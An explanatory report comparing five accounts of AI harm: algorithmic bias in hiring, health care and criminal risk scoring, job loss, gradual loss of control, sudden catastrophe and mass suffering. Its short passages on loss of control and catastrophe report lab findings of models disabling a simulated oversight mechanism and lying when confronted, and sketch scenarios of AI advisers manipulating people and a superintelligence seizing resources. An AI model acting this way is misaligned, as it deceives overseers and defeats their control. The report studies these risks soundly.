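# Five stories of how AI could cause harm: unfair treatment, unemployment, gradual loss of control, sudden catastrophe and mass suffering

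## What are the five stories, and how do they differ?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that normally requires human intelligence, such as translating a text, writing software or ranking job applications. The leading systems today are general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of data and can then handle many kinds of task. Hardly anyone who studies these systems denies that they can do harm, but people disagree about which harm to worry about. Five accounts recur: AI treats people unfairly, AI takes their work, people slowly lose control of their own institutions, an AI system suddenly overpowers everyone, or AI brings about suffering on an unprecedented scale. This report calls each account a story because it has a cause, a course of events, a loss and a remedy, whether or not it is true. At least one is already happening, while another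 depends on minds that may be impossible to create.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes the strongest AI systems as of late 2026 as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the most famous of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models were given real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

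### The five stories

**Unfair treatment.** A woman applies for a job at a large firm. A program compares her application with those of people the firm hired in the past and gives it a low score because the firm has rarely hired anyone like her. No manager reads it. She gets a rejection email and never learns why, and other firms that have bought the same program may reject her too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI risks, lists bias in hiring and lending among the harms that AI already causes.

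**Unemployment.** A graduate with a good degree looks for a first job in programming. Firms that used to hire beginners now give that work to AI and keep a few experienced people to check the results. The graduate can't find work because the job no longer exists, not because anyone has dismissed or discriminated against them. In the mild version of the story, the graduate retrains. In the severe version, AI does nearly every task more cheaply than a person can, so there is no other job to retrain for.

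In the story of **gradual loss of control**, institutions get better at hitting measurable targets and worse at serving people. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, sketches one possible end to this long process. A government has automated its police, its ministries and much of its army over the years, and its leaders no longer understand the systems that carry out their decisions. A general gives an order and nothing happens. The leaders panic and try to respond, but they have to act through the same systems.

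**Sudden catastrophe.** A company builds a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, and asks it to solve a mathematical problem. More computing power would help, so the system turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this example in *Existential Risks* (2002). His book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a version in which the problem is the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

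That proof caused no catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence against Bostrom's scenario. His machine is dangerous because it can overpower everyone and has a goal with no limits, and a proof obtained by a mathematician working with Claude tests neither condition. The proof is also weak evidence for alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of such a catastrophe, called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, but Understanding AI also considers the possibility that skill of this kind does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

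**Mass suffering.** An economy run by AI spreads through the galaxy. Some of its computers simulate the history of planets like Earth for scientific research, and the simulations contain creatures that starve, fall ill and feel pain. Their pain is an unintended by-product, but the AI systems in charge have no goal that would lead them to prevent it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) describes similar futures, in which an indifferent AI creates suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its objectives. This story assumes that digital minds, meaning programs with feelings, can exist.

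### The basic terms

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The report describes two ways it can arise. Developers may give the system a measurable proxy for what they want, and the system pursues the proxy instead. Or the system may learn the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

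*Takeoff* is the passage from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable than them. It may be fast or slow, and a fast one would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes. The speed depends heavily on how much AI can accelerate AI research, and the evidence on that from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is mixed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that the relevant skills are improving fast and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that an earlier METR study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

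A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale, though authors set the threshold differently. Grey and Segerie use the term for harm that affects about 10% of the world's population (some 800 million people today) but from which humanity could still recover. They would include mass unemployment that wrecked whole economies.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. The idea goes back to Bostrom, whose original definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humanity. Read literally, that wording would leave out a superintelligence killing everyone, since the superintelligence would itself be intelligent life from Earth, but Bostrom still lists that case among the extinctions. Under the second half of the definition, a world where people live comfortably but have permanently lost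 all say over their future can also qualify, even if nobody died.

An *s-risk*, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Center on Long-Term Risk defines "significant" relative to expected future suffering. Grey and Segerie treat s-risks as a special class of existential risk, but an s-risk need not be existential. The Center gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Happy beings would outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one, so humanity's potential would be largely intact, yet far more beings would suffer than there have ever been people. The Center's classification is more useful here because it separates the loss of potential from suffering, and people weigh the two very differently.

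### Five points of difference

The stories differ in how fast the harm comes, whether any AI has to intend it, who suffers it, whether people can undo it, and how much of it they can observe today.

| Story | Speed | Must an AI intend it? | Who is harmed | Can people undo it? | What they can observe today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | At once, decision by decision | No | Individuals, often from groups that already fare badly | Often, if someone notices | Many documented cases |
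| Unemployment | Over years | No | Workers, perhaps beginners first | Largely, given time and policy | Employment figures, which point in different directions |
| Gradual loss of control | Over years or decades, with no clear turning point | No, though it may | Everyone, leaders included | Early on; later perhaps not | Growing reliance on AI |
| Sudden catastrophe | Fast, perhaps without warning | Yes, though without malice | Everyone alive, and everyone who would have lived later | No | Pieces of the necessary behaviour, in laboratories |
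| Mass suffering | Probably late, then for a very long time | No, though it may | Sentient beings, many of them digital and not yet in existence | Suffering already felt, never | Analogies only |

In the column on intention, an AI "intends" a harm if it steers towards an outcome its makers did not want and the harm is a means to that outcome or a cost it accepts. Bostrom's calculating machine intends harm in this sense, though it bears no malice towards the person it kills. Hiring software and automated offices can do damage without such a goal, while doing exactly what their buyers paid for. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line between active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves act to undermine human control, and passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. The case of the general whose order goes unanswered falls somewhere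 between the two. In Christiano's essay, the slow decline requires only systems that pursue measurable targets, but the ignored order appears in the part about systems that seek influence for themselves. Mass suffering can also be intended or unintended. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* allows for suffering as an unintended consequence, as deliberate harm, and as the result of natural processes that no agent started.

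Who is harmed depends partly on how far events go in each story. The applicant and the graduate lose something that other people keep. In a gradual loss of control, even the people who seem to be winning are harmed. Christiano imagines investors who own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. Mass suffering is the only story whose main victims may not be human. That is a political disadvantage, because digital minds that do not exist yet cannot complain or vote.

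How people can learn to prevent a harm depends on whether they can undo it. A firm that discovers bias in its hiring software can correct the software, reconsider the applicants and learn from the mistake, as people do with most technologies. Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because nobody gets a second try, so prevention has to rely on foresight. People could reverse the early stages of a gradual loss of control, but Christiano expects there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, so people may lose the chance without deciding to give it up.

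Today's evidence is very uneven. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, but according to Grey and Segerie, these include car crashes and privacy violations as well as bias. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues report research from the United States and Denmark that found no link between an occupation's overall employment and its AI exposure (how much AI can do, or is used to do, its tasks). Several other studies found that since late 2022, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen for early-career workers but held steady or grown for their older colleagues. These findings are compatible, and together they fit the scene of the unhired graduate better than they fit mass layoffs.

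The sudden catastrophe story has some laboratory evidence. Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when the researchers confronted them. This shows that such behaviour is possible under pressure, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether it could succeed against a whole society. No one has directly observed AI causing mass suffering, and the Center on Long-Term Risk relies on precedents: factory farming, where better technology has made matters worse for animals, and natural selection, which produced a great deal of pain without anyone intending it.

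The larger the loss in a story, the less direct evidence there is for it. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody can collect data on human extinction. The lack of past cases is therefore much weaker evidence against a takeover than it would be against a claim that some hiring program is biased. It also means that the case for the larger harms rests on arguments, which are easier to produce than data.

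### How the arguments multiplied

The stories multiplied over time. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes the early ideas about machines that surpass people as pure speculation and dates the first formal work to the 2000s. In 2002, Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might come to a sudden end. He placed a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. In 2014 he devoted a book, *Superintelligence*, to the risk from superintelligence. It centred on a single misaligned system that improves so quickly that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

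By 2019 that was one argument among several. After a conference on AI that year, the researcher Richard Ngo listed six in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. He called them distinct because a person could believe any one without the others. One was that a superintelligence could maximise a badly chosen goal. The others were that it is hard to give an AI the intended goal at all; that AI built by familiar methods could gradually outcompete people in the economy; that no human is safe with absolute power either; that people could deliberately misuse AI; and simply that anything so important deserves attention.

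Ngo found the growth of the list a little suspicious, because people who keep a conclusion but change their reasons for it may be reasoning backwards from what they already believe. One commenter, who had been part of the early discussions, replied that many of the supposedly new arguments had been there from the start but had received less emphasis. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives that reply some support, since it already has a category called "whimpers" for civilisations that drift gradually and irrevocably away from everything we value. The number of arguments also depends a good deal on who is counting, so a list isn't more convincing just because it is long. Ngo later decided that three of the six arguments, and part of another, were versions of the "second species" argument that people control the world because of their intelligence, so more intelligent beings would probably take that control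 from them. A later list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, keeps the second species argument separate from the argument about competent AI agents with the wrong goals.

Research on unfair treatment developed separately, among scholars of fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and economists did most of the research on automation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that people in AI safety still often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to their field or outside it. They argue for defining the field to include any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. Official practice has recently moved the other way. The *International AI Safety Report* covered bias in its 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition dropped it, though it still covered jobs, when Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the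 frontier of AI capabilities.

### In what sense the stories compete

All five stories could come true, some of them in the same country in the same decade. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. The stories' predictions rarely conflict, and where they do, it is mainly over timing. Christiano notes that the faster the takeoff, the less likely AI is to have spread widely through the economy beforehand, so a very early takeover could happen before mass unemployment developed.

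The five stories compete for belief, attention and money. Someone who believes superintelligence is near may lose interest in bias in hiring software, while someone who has seen a biased program at work may see talk of superintelligence as a distraction. Legislators have limited time, and a foundation that pays for an audit of a recruitment system cannot spend the same money on testing whether models deceive their overseers.

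## How do AI systems treat people unfairly?

A program can treat a group of people badly without anyone intending it. It may learn from skewed records, or its makers may have chosen the wrong thing for it to predict. It may make more mistakes about one group than about another. And if many organisations use the same program, a person who gets a bad score at one can get a bad score at the others too.

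### Skewed records and the wrong target

Hiring software that learns from a firm's past records can select for traits that have nothing to do with the work. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, Baltimore lawyer Anthony May gives the example of a firm where everyone at executive level went to an Ivy League college and played lacrosse. The software will associate those things with success. Deleting race and sex from the records doesn't solve the problem, because other details carry some of the same information. Similarly, a gap in employment can reveal an illness. Records may also contain too few members of a group for a system to learn much about them.

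In the best-known medical case, better records would not have helped. American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of the risk score. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

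The algorithm did not use race. Its makers trained it to predict a patient's costs for the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor and partly because of mistrust and unequal treatment within the health system. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking only its cost predictions would not have revealed a problem.

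Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill, and the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second experiment is probably the better guide to what a hospital could achieve, since the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be. However, the patients selected by predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by predicted cost, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money.

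The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same problem, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review. HealthExec reports that having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

### Unequal errors and the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with new arrests over the following two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend,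 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had scored above 4. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had scored 4 or lower.

Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the journalists had ignored that the two groups reoffend at different rates, and the scores were equally accurate for both.

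ProPublica and Northpointe used different measures. ProPublica's 45% and 23% are *false positive rates*, meaning the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. The *true positive rate* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. *Calibration* means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in every group. Northpointe relied on *predictive parity*, which is closely related to calibration and means that flags are correct equally often in each group.

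A tool usually cannot have all of these properties, though each sounds like something a fair tool should have. For example, suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In each group, it flags 70% of the reoffenders, and 70% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 350 | 210 |
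| All flags | 500 | 300 |
| Mistaken flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there. With equally reliable flags, that means more wrong flags, spread over a smaller number of people who will not reoffend.

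Suppose the county insists on a false positive rate of 13% in both groups. It could raise the threshold for flagging people in group A, but if 70% of those flags must still be correct, the tool would catch only 150 of the group's 500 reoffenders. Or the county could look for a more accurate tool that still catches 350. About 85% of the flags in group A would then be correct, compared with 70% in group B, so a flag would indicate a higher risk of reoffending in group A than in group B.

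Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this conflict does not depend on the particular numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV the share of flags that are correct, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no mistakes. In the COMPAS data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Whatever cutoff the county had chosen, if flags were equally reliable for both groups, either the false positive rate or the false negative rate had to differ between them.

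Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. In a calibrated tool, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. If reoffenders score *x* on average and everyone else scores *y*, then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. When *x* and *y* are the same for two groups with different base rates, the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the tool is always certain and always right. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base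 rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem also applies to human judges who assign probabilities.

The effect of an unequal error rate depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova shows that if each flag adds a fixed penalty, the average difference between the groups is that penalty multiplied by the difference in their flag rates. If a flag meant a year in detention in the example above, people in group A who would never reoffend would be detained about two months longer, on average, than their counterparts in group B. If a flag brought help instead, the higher rate would benefit group A.

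Equal false positive rates may not be worth pursuing. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using them to measure fairness. A group's rate can fall without anyone being better off, for example if the police start arresting many more of its members who clearly pose no risk.

But calibration doesn't establish fairness either, as the hospital algorithm showed. COMPAS has a similar weakness, since the data record arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants offend. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found a processing error in the data that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, although it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates at the centre of the dispute. A county can calculate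 the errors each choice would produce, but it still has to decide which kind is worse.

### One model, many employers

Someone turned away by one prejudiced employer may still be hired by another. But *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) warns that when many decision-makers rely on the same system, which is called *algorithmic monoculture*, the same people can be turned away everywhere. Few organisations can afford to build their own tools. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same service to screen résumés.

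*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides the first data on how real algorithms treated the same applicants at several employers. The algorithms came from the assessment company pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed at all ten. An applicant would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. In that study, applicants were rejected everywhere at almost exactly the rate independent decisions would produce.

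*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. If every firm ranks candidates in the same order, the first firm takes the top candidate and each later firm takes the best of those left. Monoculture then changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do. This is a fair point about final hiring decisions, but it has less force at the screening stage, where a program with a fixed pass mark will reject a low scorer however many rivals have found work elsewhere. The 4% figure isn't proof of discrimination, as some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified for all ten positions. The paper also accepts that it would be especially worrying if a shared model disproportionately shut out people of one race or gender.

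General-purpose language models could make monoculture worse, since many screening products may use the same few models. Researchers usually test such models for bias by changing only the name on a résumé, as in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports similar paired tests on 14 models, with more than 24,000 pairs for each. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and by 2026 the gap had disappeared. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap.

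So we can infer little about current models from results for a 2023 model, not even which group they favour. The gaps are small for any one applicant, but a gap of two percentage points amounts to about 20,000 decisions in every million. Because the two résumés in a pair are otherwise identical, these tests also can't detect whether a model marks people down for career breaks, which may be more common in one group than another.

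### The law and *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal court in California is now considering whether a shared tool makes one decision or thousands. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. In June 2026 she also allowed a claim that the software screens people out through proxies such as gaps in employment to proceed, ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports.

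More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which Lin provisionally allowed to proceed as a group action in May 2025. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to certify much larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability. As lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants argue that Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether that logic discriminates.

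Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that each customer enables and configures the features itself, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. Workday adds that applicants reported the same silence or rejection from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If the comparison is right, it weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections, but it comes from the defendant and relies on the accounts of people who chose to sue, not on a random sample of applicants. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

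The legal theory is being challenged in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on it. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin ruled that it does, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that point early.

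States and cities have moved towards more regulation. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering loans and housing as well as jobs, but later postponed its start.

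The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and predicting reoffending as high-risk. Their makers must examine training data for possible bias, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

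### Remedies and objections

These laws rely heavily on audits, and the quality of an audit depends on how much the auditor can see. The hospital study succeeded because the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. Mobley's lawyers have much less information. In June 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A company can therefore say, as Workday does, that it tests its products rigorously, without having to show the other side the results.

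Changing the target has the best evidence behind it, at least in medicine. Noticing that a target is wrong can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the problem with using cost as the target, and found a less biased alternative, from the records of 1,024 patients. Changing the target is harder in criminal justice, where there is no good measure of actual offending to replace arrests.

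A right to appeal to a human protects people less than it seems to. The applicant in the first story never learns that a program scored her, so she doesn't know there is a score to appeal. Human reviewers may also accept the score. Doctors at the hospital could decide whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. If patients with the same score had been enrolled at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

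Some uses may be bad enough to ban. The AI Act prohibits using only a profile or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime, as well as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. The usual objection to bans, and to much of this criticism, is that people are biased too. Without COMPAS a judge still has to decide whom to release, and research reviews have found that statistical tools predict reoffending better than unstructured professional judgement. This is a good reason to compare a tool with the people it would replace rather than with an ideal. But a flaw in a popular product affects applicants at hundreds of firms, far more people than one prejudiced manager sees. Software is also easier to examine in principle, because it can be tested on 24,000 pairs of résumés and a manager cannot, but only where outsiders are allowed to run the tests.

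Another objection is that audits don't address the deeper causes of unfairness. A new target for the hospital algorithm did nothing to help Black patients reach a doctor in the first place, and a hiring program can pass every test with paired names while unequal schooling decides who has the qualifications it looks for. That is true, but the better target would still direct nurses to sicker people now, and an audit measured the gap in spending. *Algorithmic Pluralism* treats a widely shared screening tool as a bottleneck to opportunity. On that view, making the tool more accurate is not enough, because people also need other ways to reach a job, such as employers who select on different criteria.

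## Will AI leave large numbers of people without work?

There is no sign so far that AI has caused mass unemployment, though young Americans in some occupations are finding it harder to get a first job. Whether the problem grows depends largely on how much more people buy when AI makes a product cheaper, and on whether there will always be work that AI cannot do, or cannot do as cheaply as a person.

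### How automation destroys and creates work

Economists usually analyse automation task by task. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner, and software may take over only the first task. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe three effects of a new technology on the demand for labour. Machines take over tasks that people used to do (the *displacement effect*). Production gets cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks (the *productivity effect*). Technology also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage, as computers created the work of programming (the *reinstatement effect*).

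In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people perform, so

$$\text{total pay} = \text{output} \times \text{labour's share}$$

If people do 60% of all tasks and AI reduces that to 54%, output must rise by about 11% to keep total pay the same. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces will not raise output that much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. In their model, mediocre AI can therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI, provided the excellent AI still leaves people something to do.

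New tasks have not always made up for displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced US demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Over the next 30 years, displacement reduced demand by about 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35%.

Within a single industry, the productivity effect depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Imagine a translation agency that uses AI to cut the human labour in each translation by 40% and the price by 30%. If the elasticity is a constant *ε*, then

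$$\frac{\text{new employment}}{\text{old employment}} = 0.6 \times 0.7^{-\varepsilon}$$

If the elasticity is 1, sales rise by 43% and employment falls by about 14%. If it is about 1.43, sales rise by two-thirds and employment holds steady. If it is 2, sales double and employment rises by about 22%.

The break-even point also depends on how much of the saving the agency passes on to customers. If the agency had no competitors and cut its price by only 10%, the elasticity would have to be about 4.8 to save the translators' jobs. If a translation needs no human labour at all, no elasticity is high enough to save them, because the agency can sell any number of translations without employing a translator.

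### If AI can do nearly all work

When one industry stops needing people, its customers have money left to spend on other things, and workers can move to the industries that supply those things. This works less well if AI can also do the work in those industries, including any new tasks that technology creates.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model this possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the work people can. They rank tasks by how much computation each takes and assume AI masters the simpler ones first. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, and automation is slow enough, people always have enough to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation proceeds faster than investment and too many workers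 compete for the remaining tasks.

Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

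Workers' share of income could fall close to zero without making them poorer. If the economy grew tenfold while total pay stayed the same, their share would drop from 53% to about 5%, but they could buy as much as before. The greater danger to workers is that the price of computing limits their wages. If two dollars' worth of computing can replace an hour of a lawyer's time, a lawyer cannot charge much more than two dollars an hour, except to clients who insist on a human.

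Some economists reply that people will still have work even if AI is better at everything, because computing power is scarce and its owners will use it where its advantage is greatest. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and Restrepo's result is consistent with it. But the principle guarantees work only at some wage, which may be too low to live on.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has treated the severe case as worth planning for. HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he described three possible outcomes for the labour market and warned that a boom without jobs could leave many people "essentially unemployable". At the time, he saw signs of a more gradual change. Epoch AI's tests of leading models on real work suggest that the condition in Restrepo's model has not been met either.

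### What the employment data show

Two American studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a large and growing gap in their employment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual rise in their unemployment.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues (Stanford) | Fairlie and Wu (UCLA) |
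|---|---|---|
| Data | Records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month | The Current Population Survey, a government survey of households |
| People | Full-time workers aged 22 to 25, with or without a degree | People aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who have left education |
| Measure | Number of jobs in more and less exposed occupations | Share of people who want work and have none |
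| Comparison | November 2022 with June 2026 | Summer 2026 with the four previous summers |
| Result | Employment in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be had it kept pace | No significant rise in unemployment |

The Stanford study found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

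Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers left or lost jobs there did not rise. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it. Where AI mostly helps, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at replacing *codified knowledge*, which people learn from courses and textbooks, but less good at replacing *tacit knowledge*, which they gain through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, which would make them easier to replace.

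The Indian Express compares the 19% with a gap of 13% a year earlier, which makes the gap seem to have grown faster than it did. The 13% came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm, while the 19% is a simple comparison of growth rates. By that simple comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

The Stanford economists do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks justify that caution. In their occupation-level estimates, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The estimate drops to 9 points when they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. It is hard to know which figure is better. The adjustment corrects an error if the pandemic damaged the education of people who now want graduate jobs. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge universities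 teach, it removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

The payroll sample also leans towards larger firms and includes only those that survived the whole period. For 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed occupations, while a large government survey shows a gap of only 2 points, which could be due to chance. Results from the two sources are very similar for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration. Some of the missing jobs may have moved to small firms outside the sample. The 19% is therefore good evidence of a change at these firms but a poor estimate of the change nationwide.

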